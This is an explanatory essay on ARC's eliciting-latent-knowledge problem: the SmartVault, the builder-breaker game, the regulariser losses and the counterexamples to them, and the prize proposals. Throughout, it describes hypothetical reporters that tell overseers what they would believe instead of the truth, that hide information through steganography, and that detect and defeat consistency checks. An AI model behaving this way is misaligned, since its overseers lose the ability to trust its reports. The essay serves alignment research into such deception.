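# Why the worst-case counterexample method for eliciting latent knowledge yields no training loss

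## The reporting problem and the game ARC plays against it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some AI models work out facts that their users cannot check, and the problem is to train such a model to report those facts when asked. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, posed the problem in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a series of training proposals and reject each by describing a situation in which it would fail.

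Nobody has solved the problem since, and researchers still use ARC's terms for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, builds on ARC's distinction between a model that reports what it represents and one that reports what a human judge would infer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has to label verbal accounts of a model's internal activations as true or false, and it describes the assumption that makes this possible as the ELK problem "sidestepped rather than solved".

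Training a model means minimizing a number, called the loss. ARC's method is good for rejecting proposed solutions, but it is not obvious that those rejections can ever be combined into a loss. Whether they can depends on what ARC wants from a solution and what it counts as a failure. Both are easiest to see in the 2021 report's running example.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators that can work together to stop a robbery. People can watch the camera but do not know how to operate the actuators, so they build an AI system to do it. The system's central part is the *predictor*, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the forecasts look, and another model learns to imitate those judgements.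 A procedure then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast looks best.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so a person has to judge them by the predicted footage. A plan that stops the thief looks the same in that footage as one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a picture of an undisturbed room, so nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond safe.

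More cameras would help for a while. But Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because the owners would then be installing sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself.

The problem looks soluble because the predictor already has the missing information. Suppose a thief is going to hack the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. It could hardly get this right without accounting for the hack somewhere in its calculations. ARC uses the model's "knowledge" to mean, roughly, that some feature of the computation tracks a fact about the world, and that the model predicts well because of this. If people could access that feature by asking "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the bad plan without learning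 how the hack worked.

The *reporter* is an extra output attached to the predictor. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions posed in ordinary language, and the difficulty is in training it to do so.

### Two reporters with the same loss

A *training loss* is a number that a computer can calculate from a model's parameters and the available data. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Training a reporter this way requires someone to supply answers for it to match.

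ARC's baseline proposal is to collect only situations that people fully understand. A weak AI could operate the vault, for example, so that any tampering it tried would be obvious. People answer questions about these situations, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Write $z_i$ for the predictor's internal state in the $i$-th situation, $q_i$ for the question, $h_i$ for the person's answer and $R_\theta$ for the reporter with parameters $\theta$. In its simplest form the loss is

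$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(R_\theta(z_i,q_i),\,h_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is zero if the two answers agree and positive if they differ. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also be honest on the hard ones. It is not a silly hope. The predictor has had to build up an understanding of the situation anyway, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

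To see how the hope could fail, ARC supposes that the predictor and the person both reason using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. Once the values of a few variables are fixed, such as what the camera showed, the net determines how probable every value of the others is. Calculating these probabilities is called *inference*.

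The predictor's net and the human's net can contain different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Two quite different reporters can connect these nets.

The *direct translator* converts everything the predictor has inferred into the human's variables. For the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options covers that location. It then uses the human variable to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for such conversions and no proof that they always exist, but in examples like this one it is clear what the conversion should do.

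The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and uses nothing else the predictor computed. It runs the human's own inference on these two inputs and answers as a person who had watched the footage would.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds whose footage is identical, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The table below adds an ordinary, visible theft. The question in each case is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

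| What happens | A person who sees the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | Yes | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases that people can label with confidence, like the untouched diamond and the visible theft. In all of these cases, the direct translator and the human simulator both give the answer $h_i$. Every term in the sum is therefore zero for both, so both have $L=0$ and the training data don't favor either one. Gradient descent might still find the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which one it would find, and they consider that uncertainty enough reason to look for a better strategy.

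The two reporters would answer differently on the faked footage, but adding it to the training set would favour the human simulator. A person labelling that case would write "Yes", so the human simulator would match the label and the direct translator would be penalised for answering correctly. Any systematic human mistake in the data has the same effect. ARC mostly sets such mistakes aside and assumes clean labels, because training already fails to distinguish the two reporters without them.

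Asking the reporter whether it is being honest doesn't help either. In an invented dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks this of a model that calculates what a human is most likely to believe, and the model answers yes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows formally how general the tie is. It defines a training strategy so that its objective can depend only on variables the developers observe, which do not include whether the diamond is really there. The paper first considers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. It proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between models that perform equally well in training may then produce an "evaluation simulator", the paper's more general name for the human simulator. If the evaluator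 instead makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern a model can learn, then under the theorem's conditions every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator.

The result for perfect feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that honesty is not guaranteed, so training could still produce an honest model. It also covers only strategies that do not favor some equally capable models over others, so it does not rule out strategies that do. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model share one set of variables, so their proof does not address the mismatch between two nets that worries ARC most.

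The usual way to make training favour one of several tied models is to add a *regulariser* to the loss, a term that penalises some property of the model other than wrong answers. The total loss is then $L(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$, where $\Omega$ measures the property (such as the reporter's complexity or the amount of computation it uses) and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters. If two reporters tie on $L$, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for outside proposals, that better data alone would probably not be enough and that the loss would need some term that depends on the model's structure. ARC had already tried several regularisers by then.

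### The rules of the game

ARC describes its method as a game between a *builder*, who proposes ways of training a reporter, and a *breaker*, who looks for ways they could fail. One researcher can play both parts. The argument about the baseline proposal was already a round of it, and the moves go in this order:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, meaning a recipe of data, architecture, loss and optimiser. In the baseline, the recipe is to train on questions that people can answer with confidence.
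2. The breaker describes a test case, a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that test case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may now attack the breaker's story as implausible. The builder can demand more detail, point to an inconsistency, or argue that the strategy would produce the right reporter after all.

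If the builder's attack succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case. If it fails, the test case and its bad reporter together are a *counterexample*, and the builder has to abandon the strategy and find another.

"Plausible" is a low bar for a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues agree that no real network will reason by running one large, tidy Bayes net. They still count this as a valid test case because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and a strategy must work in it however unlikely it is. They hold to this standard because they want methods that keep working as models become far more capable. They do exclude some cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary regularisation to rule out anything so arbitrary.

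In a second round, the builder proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label the footage, knowing what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right, so training favors the direct translator.

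The breaker replies with a better simulator, one that does perfect inference in the human's net and so checks all hundred weaknesses. Perfect inference would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker then proposes a reporter that does the best inference it can. That reporter misses the operator's trick only when the predictor also misses it, and in those cases the direct translator is wrong too, so the two reporters tie again. Later, a far more capable system may exploit a fact about transistors that appears nowhere in the human's net. The simulator will then report that nothing has happened, so the builder's strategy still fails.

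The human simulator is thus more a family of models than a single one, and the breaker picks a new member to counter each proposal. ARC gave its contestants a general version of this move, called "get what you train for". For any loss $L$ the builder proposes, the breaker should first consider a model that chooses its answers to make $L$ small. The builder must then explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does.

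### What the breaker must show, and what a solution may cost

To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer even though it knew better. A wrong answer alone is not enough, because the predictor may not know the right answer, and then an honest reporter would also be wrong. ARC divides the breaker's argument into three claims.

The model must understand the question, and it counts as understanding if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question concerns something concrete and the situation is a clear instance of it. For example, quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is clearly theft, but the breaker can't use a case where the diamond's carbon atoms are replaced one at a time over many years, because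 that isn't clearly theft. Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence of this is that the model correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while its reporter says the event didn't happen.

The fake diamond case meets all three conditions. A model that can predict human sentences containing "diamond" and "still in the room" understands the question. The diamond is plainly gone. The model predicts the footage correctly because it has taken the swap into account.

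Christiano and colleagues say that they have no formal definition of knowledge, do not expect one before the problem is solved, and rely on human judgement until then. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, Charlie Steiner objected that a phrase such as "the same diamond" depends on the details of how people model the world, so sameness cannot be treated as a property of the diamond alone. In another exchange in the thread, a reply from ARC's side conceded that there was no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but argued that the loose notion was good enough for judging counterexamples because existing strategies fail in cases that nobody would dispute. That is a fair defence of rejecting strategies, since the referee needs only one clear failure to reject one. Steiner's objection has more force when a strategy is to be accepted,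 because someone would then have to be satisfied about every case.

Under the last rule, ARC compares the computation and performance of any solution with those of an "unaligned benchmark", the model with architecture $M_\theta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$ that a developer would get from ordinary training with no thought for honest reporting. A solution modifies the architecture so that it can also answer questions, and modifies the training, possibly by minimising a new loss $\mathcal{L}^{+}$. Training must take a similar amount of computation. The finished model must run about as fast as the benchmark and, when it isn't being asked questions, do about as well on the original loss $\mathcal{L}$. When it is asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation the benchmark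 itself needs.

This limit decides some rounds. Suppose the builder proposes AI assistants that do science on people's behalf and explain each discovery until people understand everything the predictor does and can label the hard cases correctly. The breaker answers that gradient descent may find useful knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. For example, a future model that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, people will still understand less than the predictor when the resources run out, and a simulator of these better-informed people will still do as well in training as the direct translator. ARC expects that people could eventually grasp the missing facts with enough time or help. They cannot do so within the resource limit, so this kind of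 rejection is about resources as much as about possibility.

ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so that the breaker would need a new assumption to defeat it. Thirty-two did, and won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. When ARC published the results, it sorted the main families of proposals, including the prize-winning ones, by the counterexamples that defeated them, and admitted to making many fuzzy judgement calls.

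### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says that this method yields no training loss may mean any of three things:

- ARC never wrote a loss function down.
- ARC wrote loss functions down but never accepted one, because the breaker always found a counterexample.
- The verdicts of the game cannot themselves serve as a loss. "Rejected" and "not yet rejected" are judgements that people pass on a whole training strategy, and the claim is that nobody can turn them into a number for gradient descent to make smaller.

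These readings need separate answers.

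## The loss functions the report wrote down, and why each was rejected

The first reading is false, because Christiano and colleagues give short programs for five training losses in the appendices to the 2021 report. Each loss is meant to be lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator. The programs are sketches, and one leaves its most important function blank, but they are losses in the ordinary sense. ARC found a counterexample to each, though it was much more confident in some counterexamples than in others.

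### The form they share

All five use the same kind of predictor. It takes footage $b$ from before the vault acts and the planned actions $a$, and describes the situation as a vector of numbers $z$, from which it produces the later footage $f$. In training it also gets the real $f$ and can correct $z$ accordingly. A person looks at the footage and asks a question $q$ that they think has a clear answer. The reporter $R_\theta$ answers from $z$, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

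$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_H\big(b,a,f,q,R_\theta(z,q)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega\Big],\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such episodes, $\ell_H$ is the penalty the person gives the answer (zero for a good one), and $\Omega$ is the regulariser. Christiano and colleagues suggest a lenient $\ell_H$, which is 1 if the answer is unambiguously worse than some alternative and 0 otherwise. Penalising any departure from the person's exact answer would favour the human simulator, because it copies the person's quirks.

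With clean data, both reporters have $\ell_H=0$, so only $\Omega$ separates them, and any positive $\lambda$ would rank them in the same order as 0.1 does. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is smaller for the direct translator in every plausible case, and the breaker can refute a proposal with one case where it is larger.

The number of parameters and the running time are obvious things to penalise. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues also doesn't apply to these penalties, because it covers only strategies that depend on a model's behaviour.

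### Complexity

The simplest regulariser adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters:

$$\Omega_{\text{complexity}}=\lVert\theta\rVert^2=\sum_k\theta_k^2 .$$

Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is the most realistic measure of complexity, but they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all the usual ones.

The argument for the penalty is that the human simulator has to contain every concept in the human's model of the world and the relationships between them. The direct translator only has to map each human concept to its representation in the predictor's net, which seems simpler and probably is when the predictor is small.

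The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator doesn't grow, because its size depends only on the human's net, but the direct translator may have to, with no obvious limit. Suppose it has to answer how many people are in a room. The translation may be short if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, but if it uses molecules, atoms, or fields, each extra layer between its concepts and "person" can make the translation longer.

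Some invented numbers show how the preference reverses. Let the human simulator cost 500 units of complexity, whatever the predictor is like. Let the direct translator define ten human concepts, each costing 5 units plus 1 unit for every 1,000 variables in the predictor's net. With $N$ variables, the translator costs

$$10\left(5+\frac{N}{1000}\right)=50+\frac{N}{100},$$

which reaches 500 at $N=45{,}000$. Below that size the penalty favours the direct translator, and above it the human simulator.

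The builder can try training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question. The translator then only has to define a single concept, while the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. In the invented example, the translator's penalty falls to $5+N/1000$, and the reversal moves to $N=495{,}000$.

| Variables in the predictor's net (invented) | Translator, ten concepts | Translator, one concept | Human simulator |
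|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 | 15 | 500 |
| 45,000 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 1,050 | 105 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,050 | 1,005 | 500 |

Narrow questions let the penalty handle a predictor eleven times as large, but beyond that size it fails in the same way. The direct translator's penalty doesn't have to grow linearly with the predictor for this to happen, as long as it eventually exceeds the simulator's.

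Christiano and colleagues also give a more exact example, set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and the report assumes that its size grows more slowly. The translator is therefore more complex than the simulator when the objects are large enough.

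The report concedes that the physics example is not very realistic and cannot go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. It also suggests that a method might keep working for longer in a real, messy network than in a tidy Bayes net, perhaps failing at $10^{12}$ parameters instead of $10^9$. The penalty could therefore work on many real systems and still fail the worst-case test.

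### Computation time

To answer even one question, the human simulator has to run inference through the human's net. The direct translator starts from conclusions that the predictor has already reached, so it may only need to look a few of them up. The second regulariser is simply the time this takes:

$$\Omega_{\text{time}}=\text{time taken to compute }R_\theta(z,q).$$

The program times the reporter by reading a clock before and after it runs. In practice, a developer would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and input, because gradient descent needs a differentiable quantity. The reporter's parameters must also control how long it runs, because the penalty has no effect if every answer takes equally long.

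The breaker's earlier counterexample may not work here. Translation is still slow if the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ variables and most questions touch a large share of them, however easy each step is. But since the round with the trusted operator, the simulator has had to do the best inference it can, which can take a great deal of computation. The direct translator skips much of that computation because the predictor has already done it, and this advantage may even grow with the predictor.

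So the breaker has to suppose that inference in the human's net is fairly easy. Some inference problems are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. But the training questions may include nothing that difficult, and the predictor may also fail to decrypt a message that the simulator can't, in which case the direct translator gains nothing. For the penalty to work, someone would have to find questions that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator little, and then show that the simulator has no shortcut.

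Nobody has shown that such questions don't exist. Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the ones before it, and they leave the search for a clever dataset to further research. A later essay, *Musings on the Speed Prior*, cites the same passage as a sign of their optimism. This rejection is therefore provisional, unlike the rejection of the complexity penalty.

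### Dependence on late variables

A predictor computes its forecast of the footage last. The human simulator needs that forecast, because its answers depend on what the person will see. The direct translator can use values computed earlier instead, such as the position of the diamond. The third regulariser is meant to exploit this difference. It lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's values to read and penalises the computation that produced them. It also has to penalise the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

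The pseudocode handles both with one trick. The predictor samples $z$ by transforming random noise $\varepsilon$ step by step. Given $b$, $a$ and $\varepsilon$, the reporter can recompute any part of $z$, but the later parts take longer because it must compute the earlier parts first. The program therefore supplies the noise instead of $z$ and penalises the total time:

$$\Omega_{\text{late}}=\text{time taken to compute }R_\theta(\varepsilon,b,a,q).$$

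Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and much later the screen rips and reveals the theft. The direct translator can answer "No, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor's calculation reaches the theft. The human simulator has to process the footage to the end to determine whether the person will see a clue.

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond no matter what, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have inferred whether the theft will happen, but it can already infer that the person will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could therefore stop and answer "Yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that the person will think so. This reporter is sometimes faster than the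 direct translator and never needs to be slower, so the penalty favours it if the shortcut ever saves time on the training set. When the careful robber steals the diamond, this reporter still says that it is safe.

The builder's proposal fails here even though the bad reporter contains much of the good one. Half of the bad reporter's stopping rule is finding out whether the diamond is really there. Christiano and colleagues see promise in this, because if training could force a bad reporter to work out direct translation as one of its parts, some further method might extract that part and discard the rest. They call it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the regularisers enough for a typical bad reporter to have this structure.

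### Working with too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To decide whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would be meaningless in any other predictor. The human simulator uses only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The fourth regulariser therefore penalises a reporter for working with many predictors.

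Counting predictors directly would be hopeless. Christiano and colleagues instead ask how simple a predictor could be and still suit the reporter. Write $\phi$ for the real predictor's parameters and $C(\phi,\theta)$ for how bad the reporter's answers look to a person when predictor $\phi$ makes up the footage. The penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{specificity}}=\big[C(\phi,\theta)+\lVert\phi\rVert^2\big]-\min_{\phi'}\big[C(\phi',\theta)+\lVert\phi'\rVert^2\big]+\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

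The program searches for the alternative predictor $\phi'$ by gradient descent, starting from the real one. If the reporter works only with a predictor as complex as the real one, the two brackets nearly cancel, leaving the reporter's own complexity. If a trivial predictor works just as well, the brackets leave most of the real predictor's complexity $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ as an extra penalty. In effect, the penalty is smaller for a reporter that specifies the predictor more fully.

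In the earlier example with invented numbers and 100,000 variables, the ten-concept translator had a penalty of 1,050 and the simulator had one of 500, so the plain complexity penalty favored the simulator. Let the real predictor's complexity be $K$, and suppose, as an extreme case, that only the real predictor suits the translator while a predictor of almost no complexity suits the simulator. The translator's penalty is still 1,050, but the simulator's is now $500+K$, so the translator has the lower penalty whenever $K$ is more than 550.

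The breaker replies with a simulator that stores a description of what the predictor should look like. Before answering, it spot-checks the predictor against this description and gives nonsense if the check fails. It therefore works with only one predictor and escapes the extra penalty, but storing the description takes parameters, so in the invented example it too comes to about $500+K$. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how large $K$ is.

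$K$ can be small even when the net is enormous. A simulation of atoms may involve a vast number of variables that all obey the same few laws, so that a short program describes it. If $K$ is 200, the simulator's penalty is 700 and the translator loses again. Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor also has to describe how the world starts out, people included, and that this description cannot be very short. They doubt that this rescues the proposal but say that the question isn't completely settled.

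The program also has problems. A reporter could reduce its penalty by making the search for $\phi'$ fail. If a person checks only individual pieces of made-up footage, the simplest suitable predictor will be one in which nothing interesting ever happens, so the person must also check the probabilities of events.

### Inconsistent answers

The last regulariser compares a reporter's answers across many situations. The program picks some quantity $X$ with a list of possible values, runs the predictor on $m$ situations, asks the reporter for the value of $X$ in each, and counts the answers:

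$$\hat p_\theta(v)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[R_\theta(z_j,q_X)=v\big],\qquad \Omega_{\text{inconsistency}}=I_H(X,\hat p_\theta).$$

$I_H$, the function that the program leaves blank, is a person's judgement of how implausible the resulting distribution is. Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear how to set up such a check in general, and they put the question off because they don't think it is what limits these approaches.

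The hope is that a human simulator, which makes up a convincing story for each situation separately, will struggle to keep its stories consistent. The report compares this to a result in complexity theory. A single prover trying to convince a weak verifier can work out the most convincing thing to say, whether or not it is true. Two provers who can't talk to each other would have to agree on a story without knowing what the other was asked, and in general they can't do this even with an exponential amount of time. With two provers, honesty is therefore the best policy for a much larger class of problems.

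The report's worked example again has a robber who will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Over all inputs, the vault succeeds 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of cases. Some action sequences share a property $X$, such as reading one memory location over and over, that looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor models this effect, so given $X$ it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 50% to a safe-looking diamond. The person can notice $X$ but doesn't know what it does, and so still assigns 1% to tampering and 2% to a safe-looking diamond.

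The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond. If the two are independent, the probability of both is $0.49\times0.01\approx0.5\%$.

The human simulator takes the predicted footage and explains it as the person would. In half the cases with $X$, the diamond looks safe, and the person gives about 50% to each of the two explanations they know of, tampering and a successful defence. Over all the cases with $X$, the simulator therefore puts tampering at $50\%\times50\%=25\%$, and a safe diamond at 25% too. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. But either one alone explains the footage, so the person hardly ever believes both, and the simulator hardly ever reports both.

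The report gives 0.5% for "both" in the simulator's case, which looks like a slip. Write $T$ for tampering, $D$ for a safe diamond and $S$ for a diamond that looks safe. If $T$ and $D$ are independent in the person's model and either one makes the diamond look safe, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_H(T\text{ and }D\mid S,X)=\frac{0.01\times0.01}{0.01+0.01-0.0001}\approx0.5\%.$$

This is the probability given that the diamond looks safe. The 25% figures already account for the 50% chance that it looks safe, according to a footnote in the report. The same multiplication for "both" gives about 0.25%.

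| Given $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, as the report has it | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, corrected | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The correction helps the argument slightly by moving the correlation between the simulator's two answers from about −0.31 to about −0.32, while the translator's stays at zero. In a real vault the two events might not be independent, since the vault may have the resources for only one of them. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's correlation will still be more negative than the translator's whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability to a safe-looking diamond than the person does. A program can test for that by collecting answers about all four properties ($X$, tampering, safe, looks safe) across many inputs. It can then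 penalise correlation in the direction a simulator would produce.

The breaker's counterexample is a simulator that accounts for the check. It computes its usual answers, searches for properties that would show a suspicious correlation, and adjusts the answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing the predicted footage. This could even look more consistent than direct translation, because the penalty is lower for correlations opposite to the simulator's.

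How much computation cheating takes is less certain. To adjust in the right direction, the simulator has to detect where the person's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker supposes that running a medium-sized model instead would be enough. If the human's net has size $N$, the medium-sized model $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, a simulator could run the medium-sized model thousands of times and still use far less computation than direct translation.

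This counterexample assumes a lot. Christiano and colleagues also make a more general argument, that a bad reporter can always pass consistency checks with little enough computation, but they call it "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

ARC at first thought that the main difficulty was to come up with even one loss that favours direct translation over human simulation. By the time it wrote the report, several of its techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and it was no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty, since there might only be a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. So the second reading is accurate about what ARC accepted, but it is weak evidence that an acceptable loss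 can't exist.

### The prize

The contest in early 2022 gave outsiders a chance to find a loss function that worked. The Alignment Research Center's call for proposals listed nine features that a test case might have. Several come from the rejected regularisers: translation can be arbitrarily complex and slow, inference in the human's net is easy, the predictor has a short description, and a model can sometimes predict what a person will believe before it can determine what is true. A proposal had to work in a world with all nine features at once, or show that some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together. A contestant therefore couldn't assume a small predictor to answer the complexity counterexample and a complicated one to answer the specificity counterexample.

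The last few features concern tampering. They draw on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which considers suggestions such as adding hidden sensors or running experiments after the fact. One suggestion was to treat a situation as suspicious if a few further actions would expose tampering. ARC replied that the more effort a system puts into tampering, the longer it may take to undo, so the situation with the most thorough tampering could look the least suspicious. ARC claimed that such failures were possible but did not estimate how likely they were.

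The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a top prize of $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, but nobody won it. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first 30 proposals earned a total of $70,000, and the largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. By the end, ARC had awarded $274,000, including 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, but found that most explored approaches it had also considered.

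One group of entries rewarded reporters whose answers varied, since only the direct translator can tell apart two situations with identical footage. The counterexample is a simulator that picks a random story that fits the footage, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness, so its answers vary in ways that have nothing to do with what happened.

The most common prize-winning idea tried to repair this by requiring the variation to be useful. A second AI model tries to use the reporter's answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter's loss falls when the second model succeeds. ARC's first counterexample was steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking text. A reporter could give false answers and pass on what it knows through its choice of words. Contestants responded by restricting the possible answers and adding consistency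 checks. ARC then moved the hidden message into facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder can ban irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open whether it has occurred. ARC thought this counterexample took a substantial new assumption, so it awarded prizes for the idea. One entrant's write-up, *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, accepts that hidden information is the biggest flaw in the proposal.

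Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter to be continuous. A robber might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator answers almost identically. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth. A loss could penalise this jump if it could measure how similar two situations are. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but a predictor might store its view of the world as sentences, and inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly even when it greatly changes the situation described. The direct translator's answer would then have to jump too, and the loss would penalise it as well.

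The Alignment Research Center met several other families with variations on the same theme:

| Proposed training signal | Why it might favour direct translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter that helps another model predict human behaviour | The human simulator contains a model of the human | A human simulator so scrambled that no other model can reuse its parts |
| Penalise reading many of the predictor's values | The human simulator needs the whole forecast of the footage | Fewer values may settle what the person will believe than what is true |
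| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but not reproduce the footage | The human simulator loses its input | The compressor simulates the human first and stores the result |
| Alter the predictor's state so that one answer changes, rerun the predictor, and check the other answers | A real translation should show sensible consequences | A reporter that detects the alteration and gives the consequences a person would expect |
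| Let the predictor pass part of its work to a model of human inference | An accurate description should get useful work back | The predictor describes an imaginary computer running whatever calculation it needs |

ARC admitted that some of these counterexamples were shaky. For instance, it was unclear whether a compressor could carry out the human simulation with a realistic amount of computation.

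Another prize-winning family of proposals resembled a view that ARC found common among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The builder trains a series of slightly stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalises the difference between one reporter and the next. For the weakest predictor, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer. After that, each small update should incur a smaller penalty than switching to simulating the human. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of representing the world. For example, a predictor that tracks moving objects in the Game of Life might begin to track individual cells as well, giving them very little weight at first. Even at that low weight, the cells need a whole new translator, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter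 would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stored them.

Other contestants wanted to extrapolate from better and better evaluators. Let $H(n)$ be the judgement of the $n$-th evaluator in a series that eventually gets everything right. The builder trains on $H(1)$ to $H(N)$ and hopes that the reporter generalises to the truth. The reporter might instead learn $H(M)$ for some $M$ larger than $N$, the judgement of an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but still misses some tampering. Labelling each example with its $n$ makes that mistake less likely, since the reporter must now reproduce each evaluator's errors. But the reporter could do this by modelling how the labels came about, and then its answer might be anything for an $n$ whose labels nobody could have produced.

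*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* applies a similar idea to language models. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, conditions the model on that quality in each case, and at deployment tries to elicit the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator. ARC's objection applies to that last step if no training example came from an ideal evaluator. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models actually fail there, and ARC's 2022 counterexample doesn't estimate how often they would.

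## What a worst-case standard gives a theorist

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano explains why he rejects a strategy as soon as someone finds one plausible case where it fails. He did a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, and then worked on alignment research at OpenAI (Filan, 2021).

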